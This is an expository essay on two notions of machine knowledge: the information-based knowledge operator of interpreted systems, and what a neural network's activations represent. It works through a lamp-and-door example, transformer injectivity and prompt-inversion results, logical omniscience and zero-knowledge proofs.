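# What an agent's observations settle and what a learned agent represents: two notions of machine knowledge

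## Two accounts of what a machine knows

Computer scientists often say that machines know things, for example that a robot knows the corridor ahead is clear or that a server knows its message arrived. This lets a designer reason about a complicated system without following every register in it. Logicians and AI researchers both ask what must be true of a machine for such a sentence to be true. Logicians began writing axioms for the verb "know" in the 1960s, with people in mind. In the 1980s, researchers working on robots and computer networks adapted that work to machines. The question has come back with neural networks, whose contents no programmer writes by hand.

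An *agent*, in this literature, is a system that takes in observations from an environment and acts on that environment. Its observations rarely reveal the environment's full state. They are noisy, as Kaelbling, Oates and colleagues note in *Learning in Worlds with Objects*, and many different states look the same. An agent's *observation history* is everything it has observed and done so far, and its *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from that history. In many current agents, a neural network computes the policy. The network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the agent runs. Its *activations*, or hidden state, are the numbers it computes between input and output, so they change with every input.

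One way researchers study how a network's activations relate to the world is to train a *probe*, a small model, to predict some fact, such as whether a door is open, from the activations alone. A probe is often just a weighted sum. *Mutual information*, a more abstract measure from information theory, is the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another, with no limit on the computation needed to extract them.

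### Encoding a fact and carrying it

Much of the later work starts from a contrast that Stanley Rosenschein drew in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985). He complained that most of AI relied on a very limited idea of what it is for a machine to know something. On the prevailing view, which he called the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence of a formal language that expresses the fact, or if its rules of inference lead to such a sentence from others it contains. A program whose database holds "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the ground is wet" knows in this sense that the ground is wet. The data structures need not be sentences; Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, also count semantic nets (graphs of linked concepts) and frames (templates with slots to fill in).

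Rosenschein contrasted this with the situated-automata approach, in which the analyst looks for knowledge in the relation between the machine's state and its environment's state over time. The analyst still uses logic to describe the machine from outside, but the machine need not contain any logical formulas.

The motive was largely practical. A robot that has to respond continuously often lacks the time to derive facts from a stock of premises and keep that stock consistent with a changing world, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) explain in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*. Michael Wooldridge's short summary of the approach, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994), repeats an example from Leslie Kaelbling. A programmer tells a compiler that a certain input bit is on only when it is raining, that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun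 comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. The compiler does the logical inference once, in advance, and produces a simple circuit. If the machine has another input that is on whenever the sun is out, the circuit needs little more than one bit of memory to switch the output on when the rain bit is on and keep it on until the sun bit comes on. The running machine contains no formula about rain or the ground. But the ground is wet whenever the output is on, and on the situated-automata account this correlation is enough for the machine to know that the ground is wet.

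Another small example in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report shows how much knowledge the account attributes to a machine. A memory location holds a validity flag and a whole number, and the designer ensures that, when the flag is 1, the number is a lower bound on the age of a person called Fred. The value (1, 20) then carries the fact that Fred is at least 20. It also carries the facts that he is at least 19, that he is at least 18 and, given a law that lets people vote at 18, that he can vote. Infinitely many sentences follow from that pair, but they take up no memory because the machine stores none of them. It may also have no circuit that could answer whether Fred can vote.

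In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein give the general definition that, in a given state of the world, a variable x in the machine carries the information that p if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has the same value. They were writing for designers, who can build the machine so that the right condition holds whenever the value occurs. Nobody has done this for a trained neural network. The definition still applies to the network, since it requires neither sentences nor a designer's intentions, but whoever applies it has to find the correlations after training, by surveying everything the agent could encounter.

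### Runs, local states and K

The formal framework for such a survey is the *interpreted system*. Parikh and Ramanujam, Halpern and Moses, and Rosenschein developed it independently, according to Lomuscio and Penczek's *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (2007). Most versions cover many agents, but the simpler single-agent version that Friedman and Halpern use in *Belief Revision* is enough here.

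At each moment m = 0, 1, 2, …, the agent is in some *local state*, and the environment's state covers everything else relevant. Together they make up a *global state*. A *run* r assigns a global state to every moment, so it describes one complete way the agent and environment could change over time. A *system* is the set of all runs that could occur, and an *interpreted system* also specifies which basic facts hold at each moment of each run. A *point*, written (r, m), is a run together with a moment.

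Two points are indistinguishable to the agent, written (r, m) ~ (r′, m′), if its local state is the same at both. The knowledge operator K then has a one-line definition:

K p holds at (r, m) if and only if p holds at every point (r′, m′) such that (r, m) ~ (r′, m′).

The agent knows whatever is true at every point where its local state is the same as it is now. This is the definition of "carries the information that p" with the whole local state in place of the variable x.

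The analyst chooses what counts as the local state. Friedman and Halpern take it to be the sequence of the agent's observations, and they point out that this assumes the agent remembers all of them.

A system with two lamps and a door is small enough to work through by hand. Each lamp, x1 and x2, is on (1) or off (0) with probability one half, independently of the other. The agent sees x1 at step 1 and x2 at step 2, and at step 3 it opens the door or waits. The door is safe exactly when x1 = x2. Suppose the agent's policy is to open the door if the lamps matched and wait otherwise. The lamps then determine everything that happens, so the system has four runs, labelled by the values of x1 and x2 as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let the agent's local state be its full observation history.

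At step 0 the history is empty in all four runs. The door is safe in two of them and unsafe in the other two, so the agent does not know whether it is safe. The table shows the rest.

| Run | Door | Runs that fit the history at step 1 | Agent knows at step 1 | Runs that fit the history at step 2 | Agent knows at step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | safe | 00, 01 | x1 is off | 00 | door is safe | opens |
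| 01 | unsafe | 00, 01 | x1 is off | 01 | door is unsafe | waits |
| 10 | unsafe | 10, 11 | x1 is on | 10 | door is unsafe | waits |
| 11 | safe | 10, 11 | x1 is on | 11 | door is safe | opens |

In run 11 the door is safe, but at step 1 the agent does not know this, because it would have the same history in run 10, where the door is unsafe. It does know that the door is safe if and only if the second lamp comes on. At step 2 only run 11 fits the history, so the agent knows that the door is safe.

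What the agent knows depends on which runs are in the system. If an electrician had wired the lamps so that they always agreed, the system would not include runs 01 and 10, and the agent would know at step 0, before it had seen anything, that the door was safe. Kaelbling and Rosenschein similarly argue that the more constrained the rest of the system is, the more a designer can deduce from a given signal, and so the more information the signal contains. An analyst who studies an agent in the field with a mistaken idea of the wiring will credit the agent with knowledge it does not have, however carefully he inspects the agent.

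### What follows from the definition

Several laws hold in every interpreted system, whatever the agent is made of.

If K p holds, then p is true. K p requires p to be true at every point the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, and that includes the actual point itself. At step 2 of run 10, the agent's network might assign a probability of 99 per cent to the door being safe, but K of "the door is safe" would still be false.

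Knowledge in this sense is also closed under logical consequence. If K p and K(p → q) both hold, then p and p → q are true at every indistinguishable point, so q is true at each of them and K q holds. In run 11 at step 2, the agent knows that both lamps are on. It also knows that the door is safe if both lamps are on, because that is true at every point of every run. It therefore knows that the door is safe, even if it never carries out the inference. The agent also knows every theorem of logic, since these are true at every point too, a consequence that logicians call logical omniscience.

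The remaining laws concern the agent's knowledge of its own knowledge. Points the agent cannot distinguish form a cell, with one cell for each local state, and whether K p holds at a point depends only on the cell. If K p holds at one point, it holds throughout the cell, so the agent knows that it knows p. Likewise, if K p fails at one point, it fails throughout the cell, so the agent knows that it does not know p. At step 1, runs 10 and 11 are in the same cell. The agent does not know at either point that the door is safe, so it knows that it does not yet know this.

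Logicians label these four laws T, K (like the operator), 4 and 5. Together with ordinary propositional logic and a rule that every provable statement is known, they make up the system S5. Philosophers have long objected to S5 as a model of human knowledge, because people do not draw every consequence of what they know and are often unaware of what they do not know. Fagin and colleagues grant this but reply that the objections do not apply to machines when knowledge is defined by K. The reply is sound, since the proofs above are about how local states partition the points and would also hold for a thermostat. The machine does not have to store formulas for S5 to hold of it either, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) stress in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties*.

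Fagin and colleagues showed that whether S5 contains all the laws of machine knowledge depends on the machine, including its memory. In their example, Alice and Bob are two robots, and p is a fact that completely characterises their environment. Alice does not know whether p is true. She does know that if p is true, Bob knows it, and that if p is false, Bob does not know that it is false. S5 allows this. Suppose p were false. Then neither robot would know that it was false. Bob could truthfully tell Alice "I don't know p", and she would conclude that p was false. But robots that only exchange what they have observed cannot discover a fact that neither knew anything about, so p cannot be false. The same argument works in every situation that Alice cannot rule out, so she knows p, which contradicts the assumption that she does not.

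The argument fails if p is the statement "the line between us is up". Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, so Bob knows p. Alice cannot tell whether the message arrived, but she knows that if the line had been down, Bob could not have distinguished a lost message from one she never sent. The argument ruled out this state of knowledge. It also fails if Bob may once have known that p was false, passed on part of what he knew, and then forgotten it.

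Fagin and colleagues prove that three conditions together exclude such states: the robots never forget, their starting states depend on the environment in a way that keeps their observations independent of each other, and the environment does not affect what happens afterwards. If any one condition fails, every state that S5 permits can occur in some system. In general, an agent that never forgets needs unlimited memory, so an ordinary finite-state machine forgets. A neural network with a fixed number of activations also forgets once its history grows long enough, so an analyst who takes the full history as the network's local state assumes that the network has perfect memory.

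### Bits, and what a machine has to store

K is all or nothing. Mutual information gives a graded measure of the same relation between what the agent has and how things stand. Let S be the variable "the door is safe or unsafe". Its entropy H(S), the average number of bits that it takes to specify its value, is 1, because both values have probability one half. The mutual information between S and some evidence Y is the part of that uncertainty which the evidence removes:

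I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y).

If Y is the full history at step 2, no uncertainty remains, so H(S | Y) = 0 and the history carries 1 bit about safety. If Y is the second lamp alone, the first lamp is still equally likely to match it or not, whether the second is on or off. The probability that the door is safe therefore stays at one half, H(S | Y) stays at 1, and the second lamp carries 0 bits about safety. By symmetry, the first lamp alone also carries 0 bits, so learning whether the door is safe requires both lamps.

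Rosenschein and Kaelbling's rule for combining the parts of a machine explains how this is possible. If one location carries the information that p, and another carries the information that q, then the pair carries the information that p and q. One memory cell carries the information that x1 is on, and the other that x2 is on. Together these imply safety, but neither does alone.

The rule holds for K but not for probabilities. If the first lamp is on 90 per cent of the time while the second stays fair, the second lamp becomes evidence about safety. When it is on, the door is safe with probability 0.9, and when it is off, the door is unsafe with the same probability, so the lamp carries about 0.53 bits about safety. K does not change, since run 01 is still possible. But if the second lamp is on and the first is then observed to be off, the probability of safety drops from 0.9 to 0. Rosenschein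 and a visiting student, Michal Irani, encountered this problem when they extended situated-automata theory to probabilistic information, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling report. The state of one component may make something very likely that the states of the others make very unlikely, so a designer can no longer build the components separately and trust the assembled whole. Their remedy was to have the designer assert bounds on probabilities that hold when only part of the agent's state is considered. The problem does not arise with K, because the whole machine carries whatever any part of it carries.

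In Rosenschein's method for deriving a machine from a description of its world, the designer first fixes which condition each internal value stands for. At every tick, the machine combines the condition its current value stands for with the condition the new input carries, derives what must hold one tick later, and stores the most specific value whose meaning follows from that. In the finished circuit, a fixed update function replaces this reasoning. A proof by induction shows that if the conditions carried by the inputs are true, the condition the stored value stands for is always true.

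Suppose that a designer who cares only about the door provides three values: safe, unsafe and undecided. The machine starts at undecided, which rules out no run. It sees that x1 is on, which leaves runs 10 and 11. One of these is safe and the other is not, so the most specific value available is again undecided, and the state does not record the first lamp. The machine then sees that x2 is on. Combined with undecided, this leaves runs 01 and 11, so the machine stores undecided again. The stored value is correct at every step but never gives any information about the door. If the designer adds values that record the first lamp, the same method yields a machine that reaches the right answer at step 2 in all four runs. The state therefore has to record the first lamp, even though that observation by itself carries 0 bits about whether the door is safe.

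### A notion for the designer

Fagin and colleagues call K an external notion of knowledge. A process, their word for a component of the system, cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense. The system designer uses the notion to reason about the machine from outside, considering all its runs. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi describe the standard model the same way. The designer ascribes knowledge to the agents without assuming that they compute it.

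Knowledge of this kind is called *information-based knowledge*, in contrast with *explicit knowledge*, which the agent can compute or produce when asked. If we replace the agent's policy with one that ignores both lamps and always waits, then with the full history as its local state, the agent still knows at step 2, in the information-based sense, whether the door is safe. This holds in all four runs. But its network may contain nothing that compares the lamps, and it might do no better than guess if asked about the door.

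For some purposes the external notion is exactly the right one. Lomuscio and Penczek discuss a protocol from the security literature in which three cryptographers at dinner want to learn whether one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid the bill, without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair of neighbours shares a coin flip that only the two of them see. Each cryptographer announces whether the two coins in view match, and a payer announces the opposite of the truth. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid. The protocol should then ensure that a cryptographer who did not pay knows that one of the others did, but not which. The payer's anonymity should not depend on a colleague's failure to work out who paid, so "does not know" has to mean that nothing the colleague has seen or heard settles the matter, however long he thinks about it. K expresses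 exactly that. Software can also check whether the protocol meets this requirement, and Lomuscio and Penczek report that such checks have covered eight and more cryptographers, with models of about 10^36 states.

The external notion also works well in programs that prescribe actions in terms of knowledge. Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, study ways to derive working implementations from such specifications. Somebody must translate the instruction "If you know that the door is safe, open it" into a concrete test on the machine's local state before the machine runs. For the lamps, the test is whether two stored bits are equal. Once the designer has built in that test, an agent that knows the fact in the sense of K also acts on it.

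A rule for a trained agent has no such translation step behind it. Suppose the rule is never to open the door without knowing that it is safe, and a network has learned to open the door every time. If "knowing" means K, the agent breaks the rule in runs 01 and 10 and follows it in runs 00 and 11, where its history settled that the door was safe. If it means explicit knowledge, the agent may well break the rule in all four runs, because the network may never have worked out anything about the door. The choice of notion also affects blame. In run 10 the history at step 2 settles that the door is unsafe, so in the sense of K the agent opened a door that it knew to be dangerous, whether the network compared the lamps and opened the door anyway or never compared them.

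## Choosing what counts as a network's state

For the verdicts on run 10, the agent's local state was its full observation history. The only fact about the agent that affects K is which points share a local state, so an analyst who chooses a different local state can change what the agent knows, even if the agent and the lamps stay the same.

An analyst can choose a neural network's local state in several ways. A *recurrent* network has a hidden state of fixed length, which it updates at each step using the latest observation. The analyst can use that hidden state in place of the history. A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, keeps no such running summary. It reads its history as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token at every layer. It predicts what comes next from the vector at the last token,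 the *last-token state*. The analyst can count that vector, all the vectors together, or only the action the network finally takes as the local state. The weights could count too, but they are the same in every run of one trained agent, so they don't distinguish any points unless the system also contains runs with other weights.

### What merging histories does to K

If the network's computation is deterministic, each of these candidates is a function of the history, so the same history always produces the same state. Two different histories may also produce the same state.

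Merging cells never adds knowledge. If one agent keeps its whole history and a forgetful agent keeps only some function of it, points that look alike to the first also look alike to the second. Each cell of the forgetful agent therefore consists of one or more whole cells of the other. If the forgetful agent knows p, then p is true throughout its cell, which contains the other agent's cell, so the agent with the full history also knows p. Similarly, no function of Y has more mutual information with S than Y does.

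This holds only for facts whose truth does not depend on the choice of state, such as facts about lamps and doors. Facts about the agent's own knowledge can depend on that choice. An agent that has forgotten the first lamp knows that it does not know whether the door is safe, but this is false of an agent that remembers both lamps, so that agent does not know it.

Suppose an agent keeps only the second lamp's reading, which by itself gives 0 bits of information about whether the door is safe. Whether the lamp is on or off at step 2, its reading is consistent with one safe run and one unsafe run, so the agent never knows if the door is safe.

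Another agent keeps only whether both lamps were lit. They were in run 11 alone, so in that run it knows that the door is safe. In the other three runs its state is "not both", and the door is safe in one of the three, run 00. "Both" leaves no uncertainty, and a one-in-three chance has an entropy of 0.918 bits, so

H(S | Y) = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 0.918 ≈ 0.689,

and the state carries 1 − 0.689 ≈ 0.311 bits about safety. If this agent opens the door only when it knows that the door is safe, it never opens an unsafe door, but in run 00 it leaves a safe one shut.

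| What the agent keeps at step 2 | Runs it can tell apart | Runs where it knows whether the door is safe | Bits about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lamps, in order | 00 / 01 / 10 / 11 | all four | 1 |
| Whether the lamps matched | 00, 11 / 01, 10 | all four | 1 |
| Whether both were lit | 11 / 00, 01, 10 | 11 only | 0.311 |
| The second lamp | 00, 10 / 01, 11 | none | 0 |

The second row shows that merging can be harmless. An agent that keeps only whether the lamps matched can no longer tell run 00 from run 11, but it has lost no information about the door.

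These figures assume that the agent can tell it has reached step 2. It can tell this from the length of a full history, but not necessarily from a hidden state. A network might have no clock and keep only a single bit, which stays on as long as every lamp so far has been lit. The bit is on at step 2 of run 11, but also at step 1 of run 10, where the door is unsafe. Since K ranges over every moment of every run, this network does not know in run 11 that the door is safe.

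A recurrent network's hidden state has a fixed size, so on a long enough task some different histories must lead to the same state. Which histories these are depends on the network's training, so the analyst has to inspect the network to find out.

### Why a transformer almost never merges prompts

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, a standard transformer language model gives different prompts different last-token states. The map from prompts to last-token states is therefore called *injective*. This holds even though transformers contain operations that send many inputs to one output, such as normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector to a standard range.

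The proof treats the weights as the variable. For two different prompts s and s′, h(θ) is the squared distance between the last-token states that a network with weights θ computes for them. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. Every part of the network is a combination of smooth functions such as polynomials and exponentials, so h is *real-analytic*, meaning that a convergent power series gives its values around each point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that has no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. So either s and s′ collide whatever the weights are, or the set of weights that make them collide has volume zero.

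One choice of weights that separates s from s′ is enough to rule out the first possibility, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. For prompts that differ in the last token, they set the layers to do nothing, so the last-token state is the input vector for that token plus the vector for its position, and they give the two tokens different input vectors. For prompts that differ only earlier, they set one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, to move information to the last position almost entirely from the first position where the prompts differ.

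With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts. The weights that make any given pair collide have volume zero, so the weights that make at least one pair collide also have volume zero. Initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, as is standard, therefore have probability zero of producing a collision. This remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps, because each step is a real-analytic map from old weights to new ones that can flatten volume only on a set of points with volume zero.

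The theorem assumes smooth activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside each layer) and plain gradient descent, on the whole dataset or in batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to each layer separately and to other smooth optimisers, including Adam. He notes that it does not cover clipped gradients or weights, low-precision updates or, strictly speaking, networks with the kinked activation function ReLU. Clipping and low precision are ordinary practice. It is also easy to build a collision by hand by giving two tokens identical input vectors, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing downstream.

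A larger gap lies between real numbers and the numbers that a computer stores. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a last-token state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At 16 bits per number, that state can take at most 2^65,536 values. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last-token state. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about exact real numbers, but injectivity cannot hold on a machine for long prompts. The counting argument does not apply to all the activations together, because their number grows with the prompt. If a history exceeds the model's maximum length and the software around the model drops the oldest tokens, including the first lamp, the agent becomes the one that keeps only the second lamp.

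### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of every pair among 100,000 prompts from four public collections of text and code, about 5 billion comparisons per model. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. By their count, this was more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions. The tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but for the second they chose prompts whose states seemed most likely to collide.

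*Quantization* stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. It can apply to the weights or to the activations, and the results differ. Quantized weights lie on a grid, which has volume zero, so the theorem does not cover them. Nikolaou and colleagues still found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and the closest pairs in the final layer were further apart than in the full-precision versions.

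Rounding a network's activations can make different states identical. Von Strauss recorded the last-token states of several open models on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, then rounded each number to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels. With 8 bits, there were no collisions, meaning no two prompts had the same rounded state. With 4 bits, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

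He also derives a condition under which rounding is safe. Let m be the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts, d the number of entries in each state, and δ the spacing between levels. Rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2, and so moves the whole vector by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors at least m apart cannot collide if each moves by less than m/2, so there are no collisions if δ < m/√d. For the Llama model, √d is 64, and von Strauss spaced the levels to span the range of activations in each layer. The condition therefore guarantees that 8-bit rounding is safe if the largest activation in the layer is below about 2m, and that 4-bit rounding is safe if it is below about m/8. The 8-bit condition held in every layer, and the 4-bit condition failed in the deeper layers where the collisions appeared. The condition is only sufficient, so rounding that violates it may still keep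 every prompt in a finite set distinct.

### Getting the prompt back

If different prompts have different states, the state determines the prompt, and someone with enough time could recover the prompt by trying every possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues give a much faster procedure, SIPIT, but it requires the model and the vectors at every position in one layer, not just the last-token state. Since the vector at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, SIPIT can recover the text from left to right, trying candidates for the next token until the model reproduces the observed vector. This takes at most as many trials as the prompt length times the vocabulary size, and usually far fewer because gradients guide the search. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random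 order also worked but took over an hour. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last-token state alone to future work.

Later work has shown that recovering a prompt depends heavily on which vectors the attacker has and how they search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also starts from the vectors at every position, in the last layer of GPT-2. Its method searches among continuous input vectors and chooses an actual token only at the end. It recovered 66.9 per cent of 10-token prompts from web pages exactly, and 97.5 per cent with twice as many search steps and 10,000 candidate tokens checked instead of 2,000. The failures were mostly on common function words, whose input vectors lie close together. SIPIT recovered all of the same 100 prompts and was at least 27 times faster.

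Recovering text from a single last-token state is much harder. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter that converts one language model's last-token state into input for another, which then guesses the text. The method recovered roughly half of the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. With Llama-3.1-8B, the word-matching score fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to about 0.36 at 64, though the topic was preserved much better than the wording. Performance collapsed when they trained on states paired with unrelated texts, so the second model was not simply guessing plausible sentences.

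In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to recover longer texts from the last-token states of small Llama and Qwen models. They identified about 35 per cent of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5 to 6 per cent in 512-token texts, barely more than the 4.67 per cent that a decoder identified from the states of a small untrained transformer. The size of the vector does not explain the loss, because a transformer that Badger trained to compress 256-token texts into one vector and reconstruct them got 95.4 per cent of the tokens right. He suggests that training on next-token prediction does little to make a network store its input in recoverable form, because each prediction needs only a few earlier tokens.

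Badger distinguishes two senses in which a model can be invertible. It can be invertible on a finite set of inputs, which he thinks is almost guaranteed for current models, or invertible by a method that somebody can feasibly find. He counts a method as feasible if it takes at most about 96 hours of training on one V100, an older graphics processor. A model can be invertible in the first sense but not the second, so a decoder that fails within that limit does not show that two prompts share a state.

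K and mutual information depend only on whether states differ. If the exact activations separate the same prompts as the full history does, the cells are the same and the agent knows the same things. For example, suppose a transformer computes the policy of the agent that always waits, with the lamps as input tokens. Its last-token state at step 2 almost surely differs between runs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so it carries 1 bit about safety, and the agent knows whether the door is safe. The theorem also holds before training, so the agent knows just as much when the transformer's weights are random.

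An analyst who switches from the history to the activations, hoping to credit the agent only with what is "really in the network", therefore credits it with the same knowledge as before. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from the same fact that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the cause is not missing information. They are right about prompts short enough that different prompts need not share the same activations. But the same holds for the random network, so it is not evidence that training gave the model anything for a probe to find.

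Choosing the network's output as the state does not help much either. A language model's output assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that these probabilities determine the final hidden state up to a linear map, which in practice loses no information. Different final hidden states therefore produce different probabilities, even if the difference is tiny.

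### The computer case

Alex Flint (2021) ran into the same difficulty in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a sequence of posts on what it would mean, physically, for knowledge to build up in a region of a closed system. One of his candidates is the mutual information between the region and its surroundings. Suppose a shipping container holds an object and a computer with a camera, and the computer scans the container, finds the object and stores its location. If we repeat this many times with the object in different places, we can measure the mutual information between the computer and the object's position. It rises during the scan however the computer encodes the location.

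The light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case, where each photon may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time the case acquires an imprint that carries a great deal of information about where the object is. If knowledge is measured by this information alone, the case counts as knowing the location as well as the computer does. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the information also has to be useful and accessible.

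One reader replied that the result depends on what else could have affected the case. If stray light from unknown sources also struck it, the imprint might carry almost no information about the object. The reader compared this to a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key so that the coded text alone gives no information about the message. Likewise, the second lamp is in effect the door's safety encrypted with the first lamp as the key. In terms of K, allowing for stray light adds runs in which the same imprint arises with the object somewhere else.

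This may settle the computer case, but not the transformer case. Once a network's weights are fixed, its activations depend only on its input, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware, so little noise hides the input. An analyst could add noise, or include runs with other weights, but would then be studying a different system.

Another reader suggested that less precise measurement would lose the information in the case but not the information in the computer. Even a rough measurement of a memory cell's charge reveals its value, while the imprint on the case consists of minute differences. The equivalent for a network is to round its activations. In von Strauss's results, rounding to 8 bits was not coarse enough to give any two sampled prompts the same state.

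### A principled way to coarsen

Rounding also needs a reason to stop at one level of precision rather than another. In a later post in the sequence, Flint tries to supply one with a *digital abstraction layer*, a grouping of a system's detailed physical configurations in which the current group is enough to predict the next. In computer memory, for example, billions of arrangements of electrons in a cell count as "high" or "low", and the computer's next step depends only on which cells are high and which are low. Grouping configurations by an arbitrary feature generally fails this test. If we sort the patterns in a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules) by whether each row has an even or odd number of live cells, we cannot predict the next parities from the current ones. Flint's revised candidate counts only the information in the high-level configuration,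 which excludes the imprint on the case.

For a neural network, the criterion narrows the choice of state less than we would like. The bits that encode the activations form a digital layer because they determine the next computation exactly, and they differ between prompts. We can instead use the coarsest grouping of histories that still predicts the agent's actions, which puts two histories together if the agent would act identically after both, whatever it saw next. For the agent that always waits, this grouping merges all four runs, so the agent knows nothing about the door, which seems right. For the agent that opens the door when the lamps match, it merges 00 with 11 and 01 with 10 at step 2, so the agent knows whether the door is safe.

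But the same grouping gives the wrong answer for an agent that compares the lamps, stores the result and then waits regardless. This agent behaves like one that never compared them, so under this grouping it doesn't count as knowing a fact that its network has computed. For a language model, requiring identical behaviour is also too strict. If the action is the full set of output probabilities, hardly any two prompts fall in the same group.

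Requiring only that the outputs be close does not sort states into cells, because state A may be within the tolerance of B, and B of C, while A and C are too far apart. The proof that an agent that knows p also knows that it knows p relied on cells, so it fails here. Suppose that p is false at C but true at every state within the tolerance of A, including B. Then the agent knows p at A but not at B, since C is within the tolerance of B. So at A the agent knows p without knowing that it does. Rounding the outputs to a grid restores the cells, but a boundary may then fall between two nearly identical states.

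Flint raises a deeper objection to digital abstraction layers. A computer that records every image from its camera has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that builds a model from those images and then discards them. Turning raw data into a usable model can't increase mutual information, so the measure can't show what is gained by building the model. K has the same limitation. If the lamp agent stores each lamp's state in its own memory cell, with values too far apart for any reasonable rounding to confuse, coarsening keeps those values distinct. By K, the agent still knows whether the door is safe, even if it never compares the two cells.

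## Facts the history settles but the agent cannot compute

An observation history can settle facts that take far more work to extract than comparing two lamps. Suppose an agent sees the number 3233, which is 61 × 53. The number shown is 3233 at every point where the agent has this history, so "61 divides the number shown" is true throughout its cell, and by the definition of K the agent knows it. The same is true for a product of two 300-digit primes, although no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in any useful time. The RSA cipher relies on that difficulty.

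Truths of arithmetic and theorems of logic hold at every point, so every agent knows them all before it observes anything. Under the definition of K, an agent that knows a statement also knows every other statement that is true at exactly the same points. "The number is 3233" and "the number is 61 × 53" are true at the same points, so no agent can know one without knowing the other.

*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) traces the problem of logical omniscience to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who raised it in 1962. The paper notes that changing which points an agent can tell apart does not remove the problem. An agent that keeps only the last digit of 3233 no longer knows that 61 divides the number. But it still knows every theorem, and it knows that the number is not a perfect square, because no square ends in 3.

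### Where the difference matters

In distributed computing, several computers, some of them faulty, can be made to act at the same moment only when the relevant fact is *common knowledge*, meaning that all of them know it, all know that all know it, and so on. Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge*, derived protocols that test for common knowledge and act as early as any protocol could. The test is efficient if faulty computers only fail to send messages. If they can fail both to send and to receive, the test is NP-hard, so no efficient program can run it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, cite this as a case where omniscience matters. The instruction "act as soon as you know" is clear when "know" means K, but the computers may be unable to compute when to act.

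Cryptography depends on the gap between what a message settles and what a reader can compute from it. *Zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, are a clear example. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that 301 is a square modulo 3233, meaning that the square of some whole number leaves a remainder of 301 when divided by 3233. She knows that 100 is such a number and wants to keep it secret.

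Alice picks a random number, say 72, and sends Bob the remainder of its square on division by 3233, which is 1951. Bob tosses a coin. On heads, he asks for the random number and checks its square. On tails, he asks for the remainder of 72 × 100, which is 734, and checks that its square leaves the same remainder as 1951 × 301. Both leave 2078. If 301 were not a square, Alice could prepare for either request but not both, because dividing one answer by the other would give a square root of 301. Bob rejects any opening number that shares a factor with 3233, since the division might then fail. Alice would therefore fail each round with probability at least one half, and her chance of getting through twenty rounds would be less than one in a million.

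Bob could also have produced the whole exchange himself by choosing the coin toss and the final answer first, then working backwards to an opening number that fits. So the exchange doesn't help him find the root, a task that is as hard as factoring for large numbers.

K cannot describe any of this. It is a truth of arithmetic that 301 is a square modulo 3233 and that 100 is a root, so in the sense of K, Bob knew both facts before Alice sent anything. By that definition, she taught him nothing and kept nothing from him. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Tuttle, 1988) therefore defines *practical knowledge*, roughly what an agent can establish with an efficient randomised test. Using this definition, the paper proves that the prover leaks no knowledge of any fact except the one she is proving, and it extends the result to knowledge of how to compute something,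 such as the factors of a number.

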